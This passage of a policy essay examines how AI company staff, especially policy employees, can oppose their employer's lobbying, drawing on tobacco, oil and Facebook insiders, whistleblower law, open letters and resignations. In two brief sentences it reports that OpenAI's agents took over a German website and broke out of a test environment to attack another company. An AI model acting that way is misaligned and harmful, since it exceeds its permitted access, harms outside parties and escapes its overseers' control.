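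Some of the team's gains did not last. In August 2022 Chakrabarti, who had left by then, criticised Meta, formerly Facebook, for not mentioning temporary ranking changes in its plans for that year's elections. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* quotes him calling this "a big step backwards from 2020".

Meta's Responsible Innovation team, a smaller group of just over 20 people, had a similar history. It looked for possible harms in new products, and it advised Facebook's dating service not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta closed the team that September. Advice like this may have prevented real harm at almost no cost to the company, and few people would have heard of it if the team had survived.

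Both teams worked on products, and neither was responsible for changing what Facebook asked of legislators. Their successes show that insiders can improve a company's conduct, but not that they can improve its lobbying.

### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on its Civic Integrity team. After the company dissolved the team, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to regulators, Congress and the press. The first stories appeared in September 2021, and she testified to the Senate in October. She said Facebook knew that its ranking system promoted divisive content and that Instagram harmed some teenagers, and she asked Congress for a specialist regulator and more access to the company's data.

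Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, protested that Facebook does not set out to build products that make people angry or depressed. A commentary published by LSE pointed out that Haugen had made a more specific charge, that Facebook designed its products to maximise engagement, which brings in advertising money. Anger can be a side effect of that design, so Zuckerberg's denial could be true without answering her charge.

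Within two weeks of the first stories, her documents had led Facebook to pause work on a version of Instagram for children, which no internal objection is known to have achieved.

Her effect on the law is less certain. The European Union passed a major law on online platforms in 2022, and the United Kingdom passed one in 2023. She gave evidence to legislators in both places and may have helped strengthen the rules or speed them up. But both governments had published their proposals before she went public, so they would very likely have passed something anyway. In the United States, the Senate approved a children's online safety bill by a huge majority in 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

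### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the policy department

Sarah Wynn-Williams had the job most like those on AI company policy teams. A former New Zealand diplomat, she joined Facebook in 2011 because she believed it would transform politics, and she became a director of global public policy. Her work included arranging meetings between Facebook's leaders and heads of government.

In her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), Sarah Wynn-Williams writes that she objected to Facebook's willingness to help China censor users in return for access to the Chinese market, and to the company's neglect of Myanmar, where people used the site to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. She says executives ignored or overruled her. Facebook dismissed her in 2017. She testified to the Senate about China in April 2025.

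Meta rejects her account, calling the book a mixture of old, previously reported claims and false accusations. It said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. It also said its past interest in China was no secret and that it doesn't operate its services there. Meta went to arbitration over a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and the arbitrator, without deciding whether her claims were true, ordered her to stop promoting the book while the case continued.

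A dismissed employee's memoir is weak evidence about who said what in a meeting, but her description of the job is useful even if Meta is right about her performance. By her own account, she spent years helping Facebook win governments' trust and changed very little of what it did with that trust. Officials who met an idealistic former diplomat could have formed a better opinion of the company than its conduct deserved. So she may have given Facebook more cover in her first years, when she believed in it, than after she began to have doubts.

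### The cases side by side

| Person or group | Post | What they knew | What they asked for | How the company responded | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor DeNoble | Scientist, Philip Morris | Rats would work for nicotine because of its effect on the brain | Permission to publish | Withdrew his paper, closed his laboratory | Lawsuits, a settlement in 1998 and a federal law in 2009 |
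| Jeffrey Wigand | Head of research, Brown & Williamson | Harmful additives and manipulation of nicotine, by his account | Removal of an additive | Dismissed and sued him | The same lawsuits and laws |
| Exxon's scientists | Researchers | How fast the world would warm | Mainly that management take note | Funded research but publicly stressed doubt | Lawsuits and new directors, but continued opposition to climate policy |
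| Shell's clean energy leaders | Executives | How fast Shell was moving away from oil | A faster shift | Stayed close to its existing path | Shell weakened its targets in 2024 |
| Caroline Dennett | Safety consultant, Shell | Shell's safety culture and its plans for oil and gas | An end to expansion | Restated its net-zero goal | No clear effect |
| Civic Integrity | Product team, Facebook | How people misused the site in politics | Limits on harmful content | Adopted many measures, then broke up the team | Many measures lapsed |
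| Frances Haugen | Product manager, Facebook | Internal research on harm to users | Regulation and access to data | Disputed her conclusions | A pause to Instagram for children, and perhaps stronger European laws |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Policy director, Facebook | Dealings with governments, by her account | Restraint in China and Myanmar | Dismissed her and disputes her account | A Senate hearing, but no clear change in conduct |

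The companies accepted changes most readily when those changes also served their own interests, as with Facebook's election measures. Technology ethics staff have described a similar pattern in interviews. When an insider's evidence threatened the main product, it had little effect until it reached courts, journalists or legislators, and even then the effect could take decades.

### How far the comparison reaches

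The table would look bad for internal reformers even if they usually won. A company that quietly drops a harmful plan after an employee objects has no reason to announce it, and the employee has no reason to write a memoir. If staff won half of 200 disputes, and the public heard about one in 100 wins and one in 10 defeats, then 10 of the 11 known cases (91%) would be defeats. Lawsuits add to this bias, because lawyers request documents from companies they think have done wrong.

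The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often insiders succeed. They are more useful for showing how a company can respond when an employee threatens its revenue, and how little a senior title or accurate research may protect that employee.

AI companies also differ from tobacco and oil companies in saying openly that their product could be very dangerous, as Dario Amodei has told the Senate. The public would therefore learn much less from a leaked memo warning of catastrophe than it did from DeNoble's experiments on rats. But AI companies can still keep secrets, such as what they privately ask of legislators and what their systems have done. OpenAI, for example, waited weeks to disclose that its agents had taken over a German website.

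Admitting that a product is dangerous doesn't prove good intentions. Philip Morris eventually did so, and presented itself as a responsible company that welcomed regulation. Its public statements in 2005 were rather similar to those of an AI company today. The important differences would be in the details of the laws each company supported and whether it accepted rules that cost it money.

The products also differ. No regulation could make cigarettes safe, so a tobacco company that fully acted on its scientists' advice would have had to shrink. AI has large potential benefits, and a developer might be able to make it much safer and still sell it, which gives reformers more room to find changes that management can accept. The comparison with social media is closer, especially now that ChatGPT carries advertising. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over those advertisements, compared the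 company with Facebook.

Leading AI researchers also have far more bargaining power than DeNoble did. Philip Morris could close his laboratory and keep selling cigarettes, but an AI company that lost its best researchers would soon fall behind. This is a good reason to expect some internal campaigns to go better than they did in tobacco. The researchers' bargaining power helps policy staff much less, unless the researchers support them.

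AI reformers may have less time, however. DeNoble's findings took 11 years to reach Congress, and Exxon's scientists had been warning management for nearly four decades before journalists found their memos. Amodei wrote in 2024 that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. If he was roughly right, evidence that comes out in a lawsuit ten years later will be too late to prevent the harm.

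## How can staff oppose their employer's lobbying without leaving?

An employee who thinks her company is lobbying for a bad law, but doesn't want to resign, can argue internally, refuse a task, speak in public, sign a letter, donate to the other side or go to the authorities. To improve the bill, she has to act before legislators vote, which may be next month, because evidence that emerges in a lawsuit ten years later will be too late. All of these options are harder for policy staff than for researchers, because presenting the company's position is their job.

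### What she owes the company and the public

Medical ethicists say a prison doctor has dual loyalty, because she owes duties both to the prisoners she treats and to the prison that employs her. A policy employee is in a similar position if she accepts a duty to the public as well as to her employer.

Under US law, employees have fairly clear duties to their employer. They generally have to act in its interest when doing their jobs, keep its secrets and follow its lawful instructions. Companies can also fire most employees for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional right to free speech is little help, because it restrains governments and not private employers.

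A duty to the public is harder to define. At the least, a policy staffer shouldn't deceive officials, who may write a law based on what she tells them. She can meet that duty while presenting a position she dislikes. A stricter duty would also require her to warn officials when the company's proposal would leave people in serious danger, which may mean revealing confidential information.

Older professions have written rules for such conflicts. Under the American Medical Association's code, a doctor who examines workers on behalf of their employer must tell them so. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to put public safety first. If a manager overrules them in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may argue for clients they disagree with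 but may not lie for them. A lawyer who addresses a legislature for a client must disclose that role. The rules also let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

Policy work is most like a lawyer's job, since officials expect a company's representative to argue for the company. Officials know that a lawyer might argue the opposite for another client. But when a policy employee is known for caring about safety, they may think she is giving her own opinion.

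An engineer can tell her manager that signing an unsafe design would end her career because she would lose her licence, and he has to take that seriously. A policy employee has no licence to lose, so she would have to set her own rule, preferably one the company agrees to before she starts. For example, she might present positions she disagrees with, but never claim to share them or make a factual claim she believes is false.

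A researcher can criticise the company's position on a bill and go back to training models the next day. If a policy employee criticises it, the next official she meets will probably ask her about the disagreement, and her manager can reasonably wonder whether she can still do the job.

### Objecting inside the company

OpenAI staff had some success objecting internally in May 2026. They pressed Chris Lehane about Leading the Future, and OpenAI then published a statement distancing itself from the network. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, told Transformer that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. It helped employees who wanted to distance themselves from the network, but it didn't restrain Leading the Future.

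In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that groups advocating on AI should not use astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. Days later, according to Transformer, an affiliate of the network admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Internal critics can use a public standard like this to ask management why it tolerates an ally that breaks the standard.

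Internal objections can still be risky. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff learn from this that objecting is risky.

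### Declining an assignment

Any AI policy staff who have refused to argue for a position have kept their refusal private. One of the better-known refusals in the technology industry came from engineers at Google. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine of them had declined to build a security feature that would have helped the company win secret military contracts, and that Google had postponed the feature.

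Those engineers were influential, and they refused together. A policy employee who won't make an argument usually has less effect on the company, because her manager can send a lobbyist to make it. But the argument no longer benefits from her reputation. In the earlier example, the legislator's confidence in a false claim would be 53% after hearing it from the lobbyist and 75% after hearing it from her.

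That could be a large improvement, and it wouldn't require her to reveal any secrets. She couldn't do it often, though. A company might excuse her from one meeting on one bill, but it has no reason to keep paying someone who won't argue for most of its positions.

### Speaking in a personal capacity

While still a senior employee at OpenAI, Joshua Achiam criticised the company under his own name for its conduct towards its policy opponents. His criticism concerned its treatment of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that had worked on SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes the dispute.

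In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and used it to demand, among other things, all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill, and on 10 October he publicly accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

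Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its competitors were behind Encode. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was fair to ask about its funding, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill.

Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that day that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He thought there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, and that OpenAI had "a duty and a mission to all of humanity". Appealing to the mission is a clever way to handle dual loyalty, because it treats the public duty as part of what the company has already promised. Staff at a company with no such mission would find this argument harder to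 make.

There is no public sign that Achiam's criticism made OpenAI withdraw the subpoenas. Calvin said that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more. Achiam kept his job until OpenAI closed his team early in 2026, and he left the company that summer after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, says he told staff that no single incident led him to leave. It also says he had worked on policy strategy, so he may be the closest to a policy employee among those who have publicly criticised OpenAI while working there.

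His criticism may have done more to inform his colleagues than to persuade management. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he suspected that "almost nobody who works at OpenAI" knew about such tactics, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. If he is right, many employees first learned what the company was doing from Calvin and Achiam.

### Signing a joint letter

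A joint letter spreads the risk among its signatories. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop using contracts that ban criticism about risk, set up an anonymous process for raising concerns, and support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signatories were anonymous. According to TechRepublic, those six included every current OpenAI employee who signed. Daniel Kokotajlo,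 one of the organisers, had worked on OpenAI's governance team but had already resigned.

Platformer reported that OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline for staff concerns. The letter probably had more effect on legislators, such as the California committee that quoted it when analysing SB 1047.

Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details and didn't connect their general fears to their companies' decisions. Their confidentiality agreements may explain why they said so little about what happened inside their companies. But staff can criticise a published lobbying position without revealing secrets, as some did three months later when they backed SB 1047 against their employers' wishes.

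*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, attracted far more people. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to prepare a way to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

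OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Encode also supported the letter, less than a year after refusing OpenAI's demand for its documents.

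The letter is weak evidence that staff can oppose their employers, because the signatories were asking governments for something their companies also wanted, and no company had to change its position on a bill. Many signatories were plainly worried, though, and some went well beyond the agreed text in their own statements.

The signatories include people who work on policy. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* names Jack Clark, who used to run policy at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In contrast, none of the signatories whom journalists named from the SB 1047 letter was a current member of a policy team. One would expect this difference if policy staff mostly speak publicly when their company agrees with them.

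Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind unit. These figures don't measure the share of staff who are worried, because signing is easier when your chief executive has signed, and some people at every company presumably didn't hear about the letter in time or disliked the wording.

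Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected to phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean anything from a hacking incident to human extinction. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures. I think Mowshowitz is right when a letter is meant to show officials how widespread the concern is. But staff who want to change their company's lobbying need to name the bill and the clause, even if far fewer people sign.

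If one of the companies later lobbied against a law to create these tools, its staff could still point out that it had publicly asked for them.

### Paying for the other side

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies. The PAC was created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of the total. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each, and donations from at least three more employees had yet to appear in the public filings.

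Cerón Uribe said his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He also gave $200,000 to another super PAC, which supported Alex Bores, and $28,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates.

These sums mattered to Guardrails Alliance, which had reported raising only about $742,000 by the end of June. Mission Local found that the group spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores, who narrowly lost. But Leading the Future's main super PAC had received $75.8 million by the same date, about 100 times as much. Altman had not commented on his employees' donations when Fearn's article appeared in July.

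OpenAI said in its June statement that employees were free to give money in a personal capacity. The company used the same principle to explain its president's donations, so it would find it hard to justify punishing researchers for making their own. California law also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, though it is less clear how far this protects someone whose job is to represent the company in politics.

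All the donors Fearn names are researchers. Federal filings list anyone who gives a super PAC more than $200, so a policy employee who donated to Guardrails Alliance could expect officials and colleagues to find out. She might find a smaller gift easier to defend, but it would do very little.

### Going to the authorities

Staff can also report a company to a public body with power over it. Fortune reported that in spring 2025, former OpenAI employees asked state attorneys general to stop the company's restructuring, which they saw as a threat to its nonprofit mission. OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen the nonprofit. In May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

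The former employees were among many people objecting, so nobody can say how much they influenced the result. But they took their objections to officials with legal power over the company's structure. No official has similar power to stop a company from lobbying against a bill.

Employees who approach the authorities while still in their jobs need protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 already protects some of them, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do so nationally.

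| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which reports are protected | Breaches of SB 53, and dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | Breaches of federal AI law, security weaknesses, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| Who can use it | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
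| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still before Congress in early November 2026 |

SB 53 and the federal bill both cover some dangers that aren't illegal, unlike most whistleblower laws for private companies. The federal bill would cover much smaller dangers than SB 53 does, and it would clearly include policy staff. SB 53 may leave many of them out, since assessing safety risks isn't usually their job.

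Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues report. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

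SB 53's protections may not last. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of co-author Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's November outline would keep more protective state laws. In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), whistleblower groups warned that overriding state AI laws would leave employees with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". A company that lobbies for pre-emption may therefore be lobbying to remove its own employees' protection.

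### Why whistleblower laws don't reach lobbying

Even the federal bill would not protect an employee who exposed her company's lobbying. It would probably protect an employee who warned a federal agency that a new model could break out of its test environment and attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because she would be reporting a specific danger. But suppose a colleague on the policy team told a journalist or a legislator that the company was privately asking legislators to delete the rule that would require it to monitor such tests. He would be reporting something lawful, and the company could probably dismiss him for breaching confidentiality.

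If he argued that weakening the rule is itself dangerous, a court would probably find the harm too indirect to be a specific danger. It would occur only if the legislators agreed, the company then monitored its tests badly, and a model escaped as a result.

Some lobbying breaks the law, for example when a company hides spending it has to disclose. A listed company such as Anthropic could also face legal trouble if it misled investors about its dealings with governments, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. An employee who knows of alarming test results could report those without mentioning the lobbying. None of this helps in the ordinary case, where a company honestly and legally asks for a weaker bill.

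Congress is unlikely to protect leaks about lobbying, because companies have a constitutional right to petition the government and a reasonable interest in discussing their strategy privately. Requiring AI companies to publish what they send to legislators would do more good, because staff wouldn't have to risk their jobs to reveal it.

### Does tolerating dissent change the company or improve its image?

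Sneha Revanur, who founded and heads Encode, told Fearn that the donations to Guardrails Alliance suggested OpenAI staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". This is to OpenAI's credit, and the praise is more convincing because the company had subpoenaed Encode. The praise also improves OpenAI's image, even though the donations had not changed any of its positions.

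Tolerated dissent can mislead officials about the staff who say nothing. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's proposal would seriously weaken a bill. He has read about Achiam and assumes that policy staff are equally free to object. He expects that one of them would do so in public 30% of the time if the proposal were harmful and 5% of the time if it were harmless. When nobody objects, his estimate that it is harmful falls to

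0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

But if policy staff are afraid to speak, and would object only 2% of the time to a harmful proposal and 1% of the time to a harmless one, their silence is almost no evidence that the proposal is harmless. He should have kept his estimate at about 50%, and the company has gained credibility from staff who disagreed with it and kept quiet.

Dissent is more likely to constrain a company when it concerns a particular decision and the company could lose something by ignoring it. Greg Brockman withdrew his second donation after staff warned that colleagues might leave for Anthropic. The letter supporting SB 1047 was also specific, but the 15 OpenAI employees who signed it threatened nothing, and the company didn't change its position before the veto. *Pacing the Frontier* didn't concern a particular decision or threaten the companies with any loss, and they welcomed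 it.

OpenAI's tolerance of dissent also has limits that outsiders can't see clearly. It kept Achiam on after he criticised it publicly, but in autumn 2026 it dismissed three researchers who had written to its board about safety, while denying that their concerns were the reason. A legislator trying to interpret a policy team's silence could ask the company whether anyone on that team has publicly opposed its position on a bill and kept the same job. No such case is publicly known at OpenAI or Anthropic.

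## When should a policy employee resign, and should the resignation be public?

Suppose a company tells a policy employee to persuade legislators to reject a bill that she thinks would prevent serious harm. Management has listened to her objections and overruled them. She can lobby against the bill anyway, resign quietly, or resign and publicly explain why.

### Loyalty to the team

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), a well-known study of this choice, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined why so few senior American officials who left over a policy said so in public. The Nation quotes their view that American political culture fosters "conformity rather than conviction, group loyalty rather than individual accountability". JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) concludes from the book that anyone who hopes to hold another high post in Washington should not resign in protest. British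 ministers who resigned often did better, partly because they kept their seats in Parliament and could still speak there.

A policy employee who resigns has no seat in Parliament to fall back on, as a British minister does, but a nonprofit or a rival company might hire her, so speaking out would probably harm her career less than it would harm a Washington official's. On Weisband and Franck's view, she should explain publicly why she left, because legislators are relying on arguments she knows to be weak.

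Writers on the armed forces mostly oppose resigning in protest. Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, argues that people who favour such resignations understate the harm they do and exaggerate the benefits, and that officers can already give advice within the chain of command. *On Resignation*, an article in the same journal, warns that a top officer who resigned over a policy would undermine civilian control of the military and probably wouldn't change the policy.

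The point about civilian control doesn't apply to companies. Officers owe obedience to elected leaders, but nobody elected an AI company's executives, and the legislators the employee would inform do have democratic authority. The doubt about whether protest changes anything, however, applies to the employee as much as to a general.

A diplomat's job is more like a policy employee's. Walker (2022), in *When Is It Ethical to Resign in Protest?*, notes that State Department staff have a professional obligation to support the government's policies in public. Someone who takes such a job accepts that she will sometimes defend positions she dislikes, so one disagreement over a bill isn't enough reason to resign. People who share an opinion can also reasonably differ on whether to resign. Carnegie Council (2010) recalls that the head of the British Foreign Office's legal team thought invading Iraq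 in 2003 was illegal but stayed, while his deputy resigned, and concludes that both probably acted ethically.

### Complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is about people who help wrongdoers while trying to do good. One of its main examples is the aid workers who ran refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide. The killers controlled some of the camps, so food and medicine for the refugees also helped the killers.

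Lepora and Goodin think a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much she knows and how freely she acts, how much she contributes, and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity can be wrong in one respect and still be the best choice overall, as it might be for a doctor whose patients would die if she left.

The policy employee knows what she is doing and could quit, but she doesn't share the company's purpose and may be mistaken about the bill. Lobbying against a bill is also lawful and far less bad than helping killers. How much she contributes to the lobbying depends mostly on the assignment. She contributes little by writing a background memo that any colleague could have written, but she may contribute more than anyone else at the company could by telling a legislator who trusts her that the bill is unworkable. She can therefore become much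 less complicit without resigning by having a colleague take that meeting.

The good that is supposed to justify a policy employee's complicity is harder to establish than the good done by a doctor in a refugee camp, who can count her patients. The employee usually hopes to influence a later decision, and she may never know whether she did.

### Integrity

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who can't find work and has a family to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

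A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what someone else does because we refused. He also thought a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever doing so would have better consequences.

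The employee took her job to get better safety laws, so arguing against one would go against her own purpose. Williams gives her a reason to refuse even if she calculates that staying would do more good. That reason isn't always decisive. In another of his examples, a traveller can save 19 villagers by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was probably right.

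Even if only consequences matter, the employee has a weaker case for staying than George has for accepting. George would do good by being less zealous than whoever would take the job instead, but the employee may be better than her replacement at the harmful part of her job, because legislators who trust her are more likely to believe a false claim when she makes it.

### How long would she need to stay useful?

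An invented example shows what a decision based on consequences depends on. Suppose staying does 1 unit of good a year, after subtracting the cover she lends the company. Leaving publicly does 3 units at once, by drawing attention to the bill and withdrawing her reputation from the company's case, and her work outside then does 0.5 units a year. Over T years she does T units of good by staying and 3 + 0.5T by leaving. These are equal when

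T = 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6.

Leaving is better if she has fewer than six years of useful influence left. If she has four years left, staying yields 4 units and leaving yields 5. If she has ten, staying yields 10 and leaving yields 8.

| Change to the example | Years of influence needed to justify staying |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The public resignation does 1 unit of good instead of 3 | 2 |
| The public resignation does 6 units | 12 |
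| Outside work does 0.75 units a year instead of 0.5 | 12 |
| Staying does 1.5 units a year instead of 1 | 3 |
| Staying does 0.75 units a year | 12 |
| Staying does 0.5 units a year or less | No number of years is enough |

The answer depends heavily on the gap between the yearly value of staying and the yearly value of outside work. The value of staying is especially easy to get wrong because it is the employee's influence minus the cover she lends the company, and both are uncertain. Suppose she estimates her influence at 2 units a year and subtracts 1 for cover. If her influence is really 1.6, staying is worth only 0.6 units a year, and she would need 30 years to justify staying.

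The example also assumes that she must use her public resignation now or lose the chance. If she could resign just as effectively next year, she would gain 0.5 units by waiting. She should therefore leave now only if the resignation would lose more than 0.5 of its 3 units of value over the year. It could lose nearly all its value if legislators are about to vote on the bill. If no vote is coming, it might gain value as she becomes more senior and learns more.

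Public resignations work best while someone outside the organization still has a decision to make. Balkinization (2026) describes seven US prosecutors who publicly quit in 2025 over an order to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The Justice Department found someone else to sign the request to dismiss the charges, but a judge still had to rule on it. He dismissed the case permanently, so the government couldn't threaten the mayor with reviving it.

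### Why people inside overrate their future influence

An employee who expects to be influential in 2032 is assuming that her team, her manager and her access to executives will all still be in place in six years, or that she can replace them. That is a long time at an AI company, and OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about a year and a half.

Many safety-motivated staff are counting on one important meeting more than on steady influence. This can be a good reason to stay. In the example, an employee with three useful years left does 3 units of good by staying and 4.5 by leaving. If changing the outcome of a decisive meeting would do another 10 units of good, a 15% chance of changing it would make up the difference. But she has to still work there, be in the room, and win the argument, and it is easy to forget these conditions when imagining the meeting vividly. If their chances are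 60%, 50% and 30%, the combined chance is 9%, which is below the 15% she needs.

Shaya Zarkesh's account is some of the best evidence that insiders misjudge themselves. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left quietly in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. About three months later, he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in which he writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he had left. He thinks people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that intelligent colleagues with the same biases make those biases harder to notice.

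Zarkesh also worries that Anthropic may struggle to separate its objections to a rule from its competitive interests, because there will be reasonable arguments against any rule. A policy team's job is to find those arguments. But Zarkesh is one person, and having quit gives him a motive to believe that quitting was right.

Unvested equity also gives people a motive to believe they are needed. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020), an essay about generals and admirals, says that some who stay think they are too valuable to lose, and replies that an institution that would fail without one person has already failed. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) says that people are ready to refuse one big betrayal, but gradually get used to small compromises until they do things they would have refused on their first day.

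### The public resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February with a letter that contained footnotes and a poem. He warned of a "world in peril" from several connected crises and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* joked that perhaps his stock had just vested. Sharma may have had good reasons for being vague, such as confidentiality, but readers who can't tell what someone objected to will guess at his motives.

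Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week and was much clearer. In a New York Times essay, she argued that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. OpenAI replied that the agreement already ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Kalinowski said her complaint was mainly about process, and that she had deep respect for Sam Altman and the team.

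Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread Coxon posted on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

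| Person | Post | Reason for leaving | How specific | Reach | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | Values giving way to pressure | Named no decision | News coverage, some of it mocking | None known |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Named the product and the harm | New York Times essay | None known |
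| Caitlin Kalinowski | Senior robotics and hardware staff, OpenAI | Pentagon agreement | Named the agreement and two uses of AI | Social media posts and national news | None known |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic and earlier OpenAI | Race to build self-improving AI | Named the companies and the danger, but no internal decision | Over 170 million views | Statements by legislators; effect on bills uncertain |

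None of the four worked in government affairs, and none said they left because of their employer's lobbying. They could tell the public about products or dangers. A policy employee could tell legislators whether she believed the case she had been making to them, which is more useful for judging a bill.

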